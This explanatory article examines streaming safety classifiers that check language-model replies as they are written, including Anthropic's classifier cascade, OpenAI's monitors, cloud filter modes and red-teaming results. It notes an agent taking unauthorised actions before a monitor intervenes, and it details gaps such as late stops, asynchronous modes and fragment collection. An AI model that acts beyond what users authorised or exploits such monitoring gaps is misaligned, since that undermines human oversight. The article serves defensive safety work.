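The classifier can be trained without labels for individual tokens. Training treats the first 10 tokens of every reply as harmless and gives the last 10 the label of the whole reply. For the tokens in between, it penalises frequent changes in the score and any fall in the estimated harm. The classifier thus learns to treat a reply as harmless at the start and, if it becomes harmful, as harmful from then on. Treating the first 10 tokens as harmless suits long answers that start with an introduction, but it could make the classifier worse at catching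 very short harmful replies, such as a "yes" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves.

Li, Wu and colleagues also built a test set called StreamGuardBench, which is unrelated to StreamGuard. Existing test sets mostly contain replies by older models or by people. StreamGuardBench contains 268,000 prompts with replies. The prompts come from four safety datasets, ten current open models wrote the replies, and another language model, Kimi-K2, labelled them. An operator can therefore test a classifier on replies from the model it will check.

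This table gives F1 scores for some of the classifiers on the WildGuard prompts. In the last column, a reply counts as flagged if any token triggers the classifier:

| Classifier | Judging at the end of the reply | Flagging at any token |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 71.1 | 41.0 |
| RoBERTa | 79.6 | 76.6 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 48.1 | 56.0 |
| Kelp without its special training | 84.3 | 50.9 |
| Kelp | 84.6 | 83.3 |

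T5, a small language model, scores 30 points lower when any token can trigger a flag, while LlamaGuard3, Meta's safety classifier, scores higher. LlamaGuard3 probably misses so many harmful replies when it judges only at the end that the extra chances to catch them outweigh the extra false alarms. Kelp loses about one point with both its memory and the special training, but 33 points without the training, so its memory alone does not solve the prefix problem.

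Kelp outperforms LlamaGuard3 partly because its training replies came from the same model as the test replies, with labels from the same source. Kelp also has to learn each new model's activations. Training on replies from a closely related model worked almost as well as training on the model's own, but replies from a different model family gave clearly worse results.

In another test, Li, Wu and colleagues replaced each reply that Kelp flagged with a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, and the model's score for general helpfulness fell from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or about 2% of the model's generation time. These tests don't measure how much harmful text a user would see before a reply was stopped, because StreamGuardBench has labels only for whole replies.

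### Giving a flagged reply a second look

The classifiers described so far stop a reply as soon as its score meets their rule. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower check that can overrule that decision. In the paper's example, a streaming classifier may block a reply containing the phrase "how to overdose" at the word "overdose", even if the reply is about preventing overdoses.

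FreoStream uses the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard for the first check. When it flags a token, a second classifier built on the same model writes a short prediction of how the reply will continue. The second classifier then reasons about the reply so far and the prediction together to classify the reply as safe or unsafe. FreoStream stops the reply only if both checks find it unsafe.

Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream on GPT-4o's replies to requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. The original Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 28.4% of these replies, and FreoStream blocked 7.2%. On replies from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the rates were 19.4% for Qwen3Guard and 9.4% for FreoStream. The datasets consist of difficult cases, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would have a reply wrongly stopped, which also depends on how common harmful replies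 are.

The second check can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch anything that the first check misses. To improve the first check, Wang and colleagues trained it further. They also tested FreoStream against jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals. With GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. It would have been 12.0% without the second check, which let a few more attacks through but greatly reduced wrongful blocks.

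It is less clear that their training method is the reason more attacks were stopped. Each batch of training examples gives a direction in which to change the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues take the direction from their reasoning examples, keep only the part that lines up with the direction from ordinary safety examples, and add that part to the safety direction. By their formula, the result points the same way as the safety direction alone, and only the size of the step changes. Their comparison without this method gives a success rate of 17.1%, almost the same as for the original Qwen3Guard, so it leaves open whether ordinary training on the same safety examples would have worked as well.

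The second check runs while the language model continues to write, and Wang and colleagues found that it added little to the total time. But the total time doesn't measure how much text reaches the user before the reply stops. If the second check takes 2 seconds to confirm an alarm, a model that writes 80 tokens a second produces another 160 tokens, about 120 words, in that time. The user receives those words unless the operator holds them back.

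## Checking every reply of a deployed model

Checking every reply of a public model takes more than a classifier that does well on test data, which is enough for a research paper. The company also has to pay for each check, keep the text flowing, and deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of such a system. They guard Claude models against a narrow range of severe misuse, chiefly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a much cheaper one.

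### Written rules as a source of training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English on which subjects are forbidden and which are allowed. In the example for chemical weapons, forbidden subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals, while common medications, the properties of household products and school chemistry are among those allowed.

Anthropic uses this list to produce training examples. Questions on every subject in the list are written and answered by a version of the model that has not learned to refuse. Another model removes any refusals, since labelling them as harmful would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also mixes in harmless questions and answers from contractors. When a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples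 without collecting and labelling real ones.

Sharma and colleagues found that the allowed subjects were essential for keeping wrongful refusals low. Without them, a classifier could do well in training by flagging anything that mentions chemicals.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt before the model answered, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it.

### Why the highest score so far is the one that counts

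The output classifier is a language model with an added component that gives a score after each token. If a score exceeds the threshold, the server stops sending the reply. The loss that training reduces has two parts:

> loss = λ × next-token loss + sum, over every prefix, of the penalty for a wrong prediction

Every prefix of a reply gets the label of the complete reply, harmful or harmless. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the penalty for each prefix is −log(p) when the label is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. The training loss also includes a next-token loss, weighted by λ, which helps the classifier retain its ability to predict text.

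Sharma and colleagues considered setting p to either the score at the current token or the highest score at any token so far. Suppose four tokens of a harmless reply score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. In use, the server would stop the reply at the third token. It cannot undo the stop, so the lower score at the fourth token would make no difference.

With current scores, the four penalties add up to 2.3, of which the fourth token contributes 0.36. With the running maximum, p stays at 0.8 for the fourth token, so its penalty rises to 1.61 and the total to 3.5. In a 500-token reply, a false alarm at the third token would count 498 times. The training penalty thus reflects the harm of a wrongful stop, which deprives the user of the rest of the reply.

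In a harmful reply, the running maximum has the opposite effect. Once the score has been high, later low scores are not penalized, because the server would already have stopped the reply.

The running maximum also makes training less stable, because only the highest-scoring token affects how the classifier changes. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the current scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

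### The first red-teaming test

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited 405 people to do this, and about 183 took an active part. It gave them ten questions about weapons, all of which the system should refuse to answer. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field.

A language model compared each answer with that of a model without safeguards, and the answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail. The participants submitted 113 reports over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. No report had successful answers to all ten questions, and nine had successful answers to more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as those of the unguarded model, no report had more than five successes.

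Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to explain why partial success might be tolerable. In the model, making a weapon takes 50 steps, and someone with full answers has a 95% chance of completing each one, so the chance of completing all 50 is about 8%. If the classifiers reduce the average chance per step to 77%, their estimate from the most successful participant's results, the overall chance falls to about 2 in a million. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a failed step ends the attempt, but people can ask follow-up questions and try again, so the protection would be weaker.

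The red-teaming result also came from a prototype that was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version that covered only chemical weapons, with a smaller model (Claude 3.5 Haiku), a longer list of allowed subjects and recalibrated thresholds. In automated tests with jailbreak techniques left out of the training data, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of 19 conversations. Another sample could easily have given anywhere from a dozen to more than two dozen.

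The 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38 points therefore apply to different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved methods to the wider range of weapons from the bounty programme, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, and nobody had specifically tried to break that version.

The practical version added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues based this on Anthropic's list prices and on an average prompt of 19,323 tokens and an average reply of 607. Both classifiers used the same small model, so about 97% of the added cost came from reading the prompt. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each finished reply once. Scoring tokens as they arrive needn't cost much more if the classifier reads each token only once, as Qwen3Guard's streaming version does.

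### A stop that came 128 tokens late

A classifier can recognise harm correctly but too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts and, when the output classifier flagged a reply, cut it off at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A language model judged that 117 of the shortened replies, or 1.17% of all attempts, were already harmful. They assumed that the server would stop sending text immediately.

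The bounty programme had shown that a real server may not stop a reply as soon as it is flagged. The classifier had flagged one participant's harmful replies, but a fault in the surrounding software let the user receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 96 words, after the flag, so the participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. In the exposure sum, this delay counts as part of the stop time, and at 80 tokens a second it lasted up to 1.6 seconds.

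Testing the classifier on saved replies would not have revealed this fault, because all the scores were right. An operator also has to test the mechanism that stops a reply. For instance, it could set the classifier to flag a harmless code word, have the model write a text containing that word, and count the tokens that still reach the user's device.

Cunningham and colleagues came to the same conclusion a year later. After finding more software bugs that worked as jailbreaks, they recommended testing the entire system in every environment where it runs. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a configuration error disconnects it from the stream.

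### Reading the reply together with the prompt

The 2025 output classifier processed the reply without the prompt, but a reply's meaning can depend on the question. For example, "Yes, use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be about bread dough or poison.

Further testing found attacks that exploited this gap, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then reads the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, with the prompt still in its context. The server stores the classifier's computation on the prompt to avoid repeating it for every batch. The existing input classifier worked well as the exchange classifier without any special training.

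Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by having red-teamers try to get answers to eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

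The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The time needed to find an attack that got answers to all eight questions is better evidence of improvement. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four on the older design took 27 hours on average.

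The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger model now read the replies.

### A probe that costs almost nothing

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a first check light enough to run on everything. They chose a linear probe, a very simple classifier whose inputs are the activations of the model writing the reply. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight learned in training, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability.

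The operations are easy to count. In their example, the guarded model has 46 layers, and each layer computes 4,096 activations per token. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

> 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier has to process the text itself, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters, therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, 21,000 times as many as the probe. The guarded model in the example has 27 billion parameters and needs about 54 billion. The small classifier would add 15% to that, while the probe would add less than 0.001%.

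The probe in the experiments used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and it missed more attacks when it used fewer layers. Two changes to its training also made a large difference.

The first was smoothing. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. A raw score is the probe's total before it is converted into a probability. It can be any positive or negative number, and 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one alarming word scores +10. On its own, that word would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average is −2.2, which corresponds to about 10%, so the reply continues.

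Smoothing also delays correct alarms. If a reply turns harmful and the raw score jumps from −3 to +5, the average takes seven tokens to rise above 0, which adds to the evidence time. Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths and got the best results at around 16 tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the server has to store only one number per reply.

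The second change dealt with harmless openings. Training on whole-reply labels raises their scores, as with the opening about scam emails, so Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a different weight in the loss:

> weight of a token = e^(its smoothed score) ÷ sum of e^(smoothed score) over all tokens

In a harmful reply with 100 opening tokens that score −4 and 20 later tokens that score +3, the opening makes up 83% of the reply but gets less than 0.5% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the whole reply is labeled "harmful". To keep the loss low, it still has to score some tokens as harmful, because the weights always add up to 1. If all 120 tokens scored −4, they would share the weight equally and the loss would be large.

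In a harmless reply, the same formula gives nearly all the weight to any passage that the probe wrongly scores as harmful, so training focuses on the mistakes that would wrongly stop the reply.

This also changes what the score means. The 2025 classifier learned to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful, while the probe learns mainly to recognise harm that has already appeared. The probe should therefore flag fewer harmless openings, but it gives less warning.

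On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe let about 1.4% succeed. It did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third the size. But the test counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, so a flag on the last line counted as much as one on the first. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the results look too good. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

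### The cascade

A probe that flags too many scientists can still serve as a filter in a cascade, though it would be a poor choice for making the final decision. If it flags a harmless question, the second check takes a little extra computing, and the user gets an answer if that check clears the question.

Cunningham and colleagues had already built a cascade from two separate classifiers. The smaller one, a third of the size of the larger, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 100 units of compute, this cascade takes 33 for the first check and 10 for the second. The first check, which was supposed to need little compute, therefore used more than three-quarters of the total.

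Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of those 33 units. The production system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the total falls from 43 units to about 5.5. This eightfold reduction matches the paper's figure.

When the probe sends a conversation on, the system combines the raw scores of both checks:

> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

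If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, or a probability of 33%. If the probe gives +4 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is +1.75, or 85%. The larger classifier can therefore cancel the probe's alarm, but it has to disagree more strongly when the probe is more certain. In FreoStream, a "safe" verdict from the second check always let the reply continue.

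Combining the scores works well because the two checks tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the model's activations, while the larger classifier reads the text. On the jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either check alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weighting of the two scores on the same data they used for testing, which slightly overstates the result, but weighting them equally did nearly as well.

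The system can stop a reply midway. The paper doesn't report how long the second check takes or whether the server holds text back during it, so it is unclear how much text reaches a user before a stop.

### What the new system achieved

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the new system in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring conversations without affecting them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of every million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would flag about 500. The flag rate doesn't measure how many of those 500 were harmful.

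In red-teaming, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs as follows, with the cost of the earlier generation set at 100:

| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
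| Earlier generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the clearest improvement. The new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, whereas the 2025 estimate suggests the earlier generation added roughly 25%.

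The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the earlier generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would produce one or none more than one time in ten. Anthropic also changed the test conditions for the two cascades by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top payment to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rate somewhat more impressive.

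A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined people find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two separate classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. People can still sometimes get past these systems by disguising their requests.

### Why the earlier system has two refusal rates

The 2026 paper's table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% for the earlier generation, so the new rate of 0.05% is a drop of about a third. The paper's summary instead compares the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the drop look more than sevenfold.

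The two figures come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues measured how much their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals in 5,000 conversations. When setting the thresholds, they allowed an increase of up to 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, covering all four kinds of weapons, and set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They then measured refusals in the first week of real use.

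Much of the difference may therefore come from the thresholds. The comparison within the 2026 paper is fairer because Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the classifiers in a similar way and counted vulnerabilities for each design. In that comparison, the final system refuses slightly more queries than either of the two designs before it.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses a check that takes little compute followed by one that takes more, but its first check has an easier task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, describes how this works for cybersecurity. A fast classifier determines only whether the material is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model reasons about the reply, assigns it to a threat category, and determines whether the user may see it. The categories range from educational material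 that someone could misuse to plainly harmful actions such as stealing passwords.

A topic is usually clear from the first few sentences, so a small classifier can recognise it reliably. However, the filter also sends every harmless question about the topic to the second model, which then has to distinguish students from attackers. Anthropic's probe looks for harm from the start, which is harder, but it can let most school chemistry through without a second check.

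The second check described for GPT-5.4 decides whether the user can see the reply, so it takes place before the reply is shown. For some customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the company instead blocks messages asynchronously. The check then runs alongside the reply, so some of the text may appear before the block takes effect.

OpenAI added activation classifiers with the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Like Anthropic's probe, they read the model's internal activations, and they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how they work in that model. If the activations suggest harmful text may be coming, the server pauses the stream to the user. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the reply, and if not, the stream resumes.

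With FreoStream, text could keep reaching the user during the second check. Pausing the reply prevents this, and only users whose replies trigger the first check have to wait.

OpenAI applies this pause to higher-risk uses. For all conversations with GPT-6 Astra, it runs the topic filter and the reasoning monitor, which now cover biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers run together, including some that read activations, and if any of them flags material, that material goes to the monitor. Like Kelp, the activation classifiers have to be trained separately for each model.

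These are the points at which each system acts:

| System | First check | Effect on a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Input classifier on the prompt, then a score for every token of the reply | Blocks the prompt or stops the reply midway |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Probe on every exchange | Stops it midway |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4, cybersecurity | Topic classifier | Blocks it before release; for some customers, blocks it while the check runs alongside |
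| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, higher-risk uses | Activation classifier | Pauses it midway, then blocks the rest |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, all conversations | Topic classifiers | Blocks it in real time; OpenAI doesn't specify whether part of it can appear first |

### How well OpenAI's checks work

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare than Anthropic's. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because this figure counts activity that is only potentially harmful, blocking more harmless work would also raise it. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards get in the way of ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

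According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on for both kinds of mistake. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't show how much the classifiers contributed, and a biology test set contains a far larger share of difficult cases than everyday traffic.

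Four private organisations also tried to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. OpenAI told them which stage had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker would not know. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which take into account how capable the model remains under the attack. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacking software, and the company added protections against them.

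OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of these interruptions come from another monitor, which checks whether the model itself is doing something the user didn't authorise. It reads the model's reasoning and actions when the model works as an agent, for example by editing files or running programs. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, users may be able to review a paused task and let it continue, but tasks run through the programming interface stop.

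This monitor runs alongside the agent's work, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agent can take harmful actions before the monitor intervenes. Stopping a text reply late still keeps the user from seeing the rest of it, but stopping an agent late does not undo what it has already done, such as deleting a folder.

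## Holding output back, or showing it and cutting it off

An operator that can score a reply while the model is writing it still has to decide when to show the text. With the same classifier, users can see a paragraph of harmful text or none, depending on when the server releases it.

### Four ways to release a reply

The most cautious choice is to check the whole reply before showing any of it. The classifier can then take the ending into account, and because it judges each reply only once, it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm than if it judged successive prefixes. However, a 500-token reply takes just over 6 seconds to generate at 80 tokens a second, and the screen stays empty until the check is over. The wait is annoying in a quick chat, but it hardly matters to a program that needs the complete answer anyway, or to someone who has already waited a minute for the model to finish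 reasoning.

With a moving window, the operator releases text continuously but always keeps the newest part in a buffer, like the 58 tokens in the earlier example. If the buffer is longer than the exposure sum requires, it also gives some protection against software faults. A buffer with 128 tokens to spare would have contained the fault in Anthropic's bounty programme.

The operator can also show each word immediately and cut the reply off when the classifier flags it. Harmless replies then arrive without delay, but the user keeps whatever came before the cut. This may be acceptable for long instructions, which are often useless without their later steps. But a user can ask for the next step in a new request and collect another fragment before each cut. The operator therefore needs to notice when one account has many replies cut off.

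Finally, the app can remove the text already on the screen after cutting off the output. The user receives as much text as with a simple cut, but has less time to read it.

| Choice | Wait before the first words of a 500-token reply | What the user may receive before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply | Just over 6 seconds, plus the check | Nothing that the classifier flags |
| Hold back the newest 58 tokens | About 0.7 seconds | Harmful text that the classifier recognises too late for the buffer |
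| Show and cut | None | Everything up to the cut |
| Show and withdraw | None | Everything up to the cut, until the app removes it |

### SentGuard's hidden sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moving window one sentence long. The model writes its first sentence into a hidden buffer. While it writes the second, a classifier checks the first, and the server releases the first sentence if it passes. The classifier then reads both sentences together with the user's question while the model writes the third. The check therefore runs during time the model needs for writing anyway.

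The software ends a "sentence" at every full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or comma, so "Sure, here is an example." counts as two. In the test replies, these pieces averaged about 10 tokens, or 7 or 8 words. The software has no special rule for decimals, web addresses or computer code, so it would split "3.5" at the point and could hold back a long stretch of code that contains none of these punctuation marks.

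To train the classifier, Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 61,500 examples. Around 8,900 are complete conversations, and the rest are cut off partway through the reply. Some examples come from a public collection. For others, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and had language models write both safe and unsafe replies. Lenin and colleagues did much the same to keep their classifier from reacting only to the prompt.

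For each unsafe reply, the dataset records the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. Prefixes that end before that sentence are labelled "safe". The researchers took up to three prefixes that end at or just after it, plus the complete reply, and labelled them "unsafe". Prefixes with signs of risk but too little evidence for a firm judgment are labelled "uncertain".

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones, which took two hours on a single graphics processor. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, adding the partial conversations raised the share of harmful replies that the classifier flagged within the first two pieces from 61% to 89%.

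This table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard. A harmless reply counts as flagged if the classifier flags it at any point:

| Test set | SentGuard: harmful replies flagged within two pieces | SentGuard: harmless replies flagged | Qwen3Guard: harmful replies flagged within two pieces | Qwen3Guard: harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
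| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 7.4% | 69.6% | 9.3% |

SentGuard is clearly faster to flag harmful replies, and on average it flags fewer harmless ones. Its advantage on StreamSafe is partly due to its training examples coming from the same dataset. These figures also use a strict setting in which an "uncertain" verdict stops the reply. An operator could let such replies continue, which would reduce wrongful stops but delay some correct ones.

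The two pieces are counted from the start of the reply, as is the Streaming Content Monitor's 18%, so the 90.5% doesn't measure exposure to harmful text. On WildGuardTest, the classifier flagged 83% of harmful replies after the first piece. Seven or eight words seldom contain anything dangerous, so many of these early flags probably reflect a dangerous request and a sign that the model is about to comply. When a reply is flagged this early, a hidden buffer keeps the user from seeing any of it. It is hard to tell from the averages how SentGuard would handle replies that turn harmful late.

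### What a short window can hide

Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by replaying saved replies at different writing speeds, with 16 pieces per reply. If the model paused for every check, the reply would take 576 milliseconds longer. With the hidden buffer, it would take 36 milliseconds longer at any speed up to 160 tokens a second, because every check except the last runs while the model is still writing.

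Holding output back also delays the first words. At 80 tokens a second, the model takes 125 milliseconds to write the first piece, and the check brings the wait to about 160 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

The overlap works as long as the model takes longer to write a piece than the classifier takes to check one. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes a 10-token piece in 31 milliseconds, faster than the classifier can check it, so the text has to wait and the added delay rises to about a tenth of a second. At 1,000 tokens a second, which some models now reach, the same formula gives a delay of more than 0.4 seconds for a reply that takes 0.16 seconds to write. An operator with a model this fast would do better to check longer pieces.

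These delays were simulated with a fixed time for every check, so they leave out queues on a busy server and the extra time the classifier needs to read longer replies.

A one-piece buffer covers the classifier's running time but very little evidence time. Suppose a reply lists four household products, one per piece, and only the fifth piece explains that mixing them produces a poisonous gas. The classifier may correctly stop the fifth piece, but the list has already reached the user. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the server cannot take back released text after a later verdict. Holding back five pieces instead of one would have kept the list hidden, but the reply would have started about half a second later.

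### What cloud providers offer developers

A developer who builds a chatbot on someone else's model usually chooses between these methods with a setting. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure by default collects the reply in a buffer, runs its filters on it and releases it in chunks. If a chunk breaks the rules, the user receives an error instead.

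Developers can switch to an "asynchronous filter", which sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft warns that users may then see harmful text that the default would have blocked, and guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A model can write that much, around 170 words, in 3 seconds, while a person needs about 40 seconds to read it.

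Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for apps that can't remove text once they have shown it. It suggests the asynchronous filter for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants. Customers also have a legal reason to keep the default, because Microsoft's commitment to them on copyright claims may not cover protected material that the filter flags only after sending it.

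In asynchronous mode, the server regularly reports how much of the text the filters have checked. An app could use these reports to build its own buffer, displaying only checked text, or to decide what to remove. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the filter stops the reply. The report that comes with the stop covers almost 1,000 characters, so the app can determine roughly which text to hide but not which line caused the stop.

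Developers have an obvious reason to switch to the asynchronous filter, because it can make text flow more smoothly. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for people who build AI apps, passes on users' advice to select this filter when replies from Azure arrive slowly and in big chunks. But the text is then no longer checked before it is displayed. Switching has also become easier. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an earlier version of its documentation, offered the asynchronous filter only as a preview for approved customers, and any customer can now turn it on.

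Even the default doesn't guarantee that a filter has checked the text. If the filtering system is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and includes an error message in the response, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. An app that doesn't look for this message will show unchecked text as if it had passed.

Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, has two modes, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. The default, synchronous mode holds back one or more chunks until the scan finishes. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. AWS warns that chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan is complete, but it gives no limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters, so a developer would have to measure how much text users could see before blocking starts.

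The asynchronous mode also can't mask personal information, because the information is already on the user's screen. In synchronous mode, the filter can replace a name or an email address with a placeholder and let the rest of the reply through.

### NVIDIA's unusual default

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that developers can run with a model of their choice. According to its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit collects output in chunks of 200 tokens and checks each chunk along with the last 50 tokens of the previous one. The overlap helps when a sentence starts in one chunk and ends in the next.

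Unlike Azure and Bedrock, the toolkit by default sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error, but the user has already received the chunk's 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A developer can reverse the order by turning off the "stream_first" setting.

Sending each chunk before checking it, which is the default, saves only the time the check takes. In both modes, the toolkit first waits for 200 tokens to accumulate, which takes 2.5 seconds at 80 tokens a second. If the check takes 0.1 seconds, the user sees the first words after 2.5 seconds instead of 2.6, but may be exposed to up to 150 unchecked words.

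Smaller chunks shorten the wait much more. NVIDIA's example for low latency uses chunks of 50 tokens, which are ready after 0.6 seconds, but it still sends them before checking them. Its example for maximum safety uses chunks of 300 tokens, which take 3.75 seconds, and checks them before sending them. A developer could also check 50-token chunks before sending them, which would give a fairly quick start without showing text that the check blocks.

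The disadvantage is that the classifier has less text to judge at each check. With 50-token chunks and 20 tokens of overlap, it reads only about 50 words at a time. If a reply names a chemical in its first paragraph and gives the quantities in its fourth, no single check covers both. Even the largest of these settings covers only 375 tokens. SentGuard avoids this by reading the reply from the beginning at every check, which takes more computation as the reply grows.

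| Service and mode | Default? | What may reach the user before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, buffered | Yes | Nothing that the filter flags |
| Azure, asynchronous | No | About 1,000 characters |
| Bedrock, synchronous | Yes | Nothing that the filter flags |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | No | Everything sent before the scan finishes |
| NeMo Guardrails, sending first | Yes | The whole flagged chunk, 200 tokens unless the developer changes it |
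| NeMo Guardrails, checking first | No | Nothing that the check blocks |

### Answers that vanish from the screen

Microsoft strongly recommends that developers who choose the asynchronous filter add another safeguard, such as redacting text that the app has already shown. Users have seen some chatbots do this. Microsoft's own Bing chatbot deleted answers partway through in 2023, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became well known for it in January 2025.

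Fortune (2025) reported that when DeepSeek was asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the answer and offered to talk about something else. The answer was "harmful" only by the standards of Chinese censorship, but an operator could withdraw a recipe for poison in the same way and would run into the same problems.

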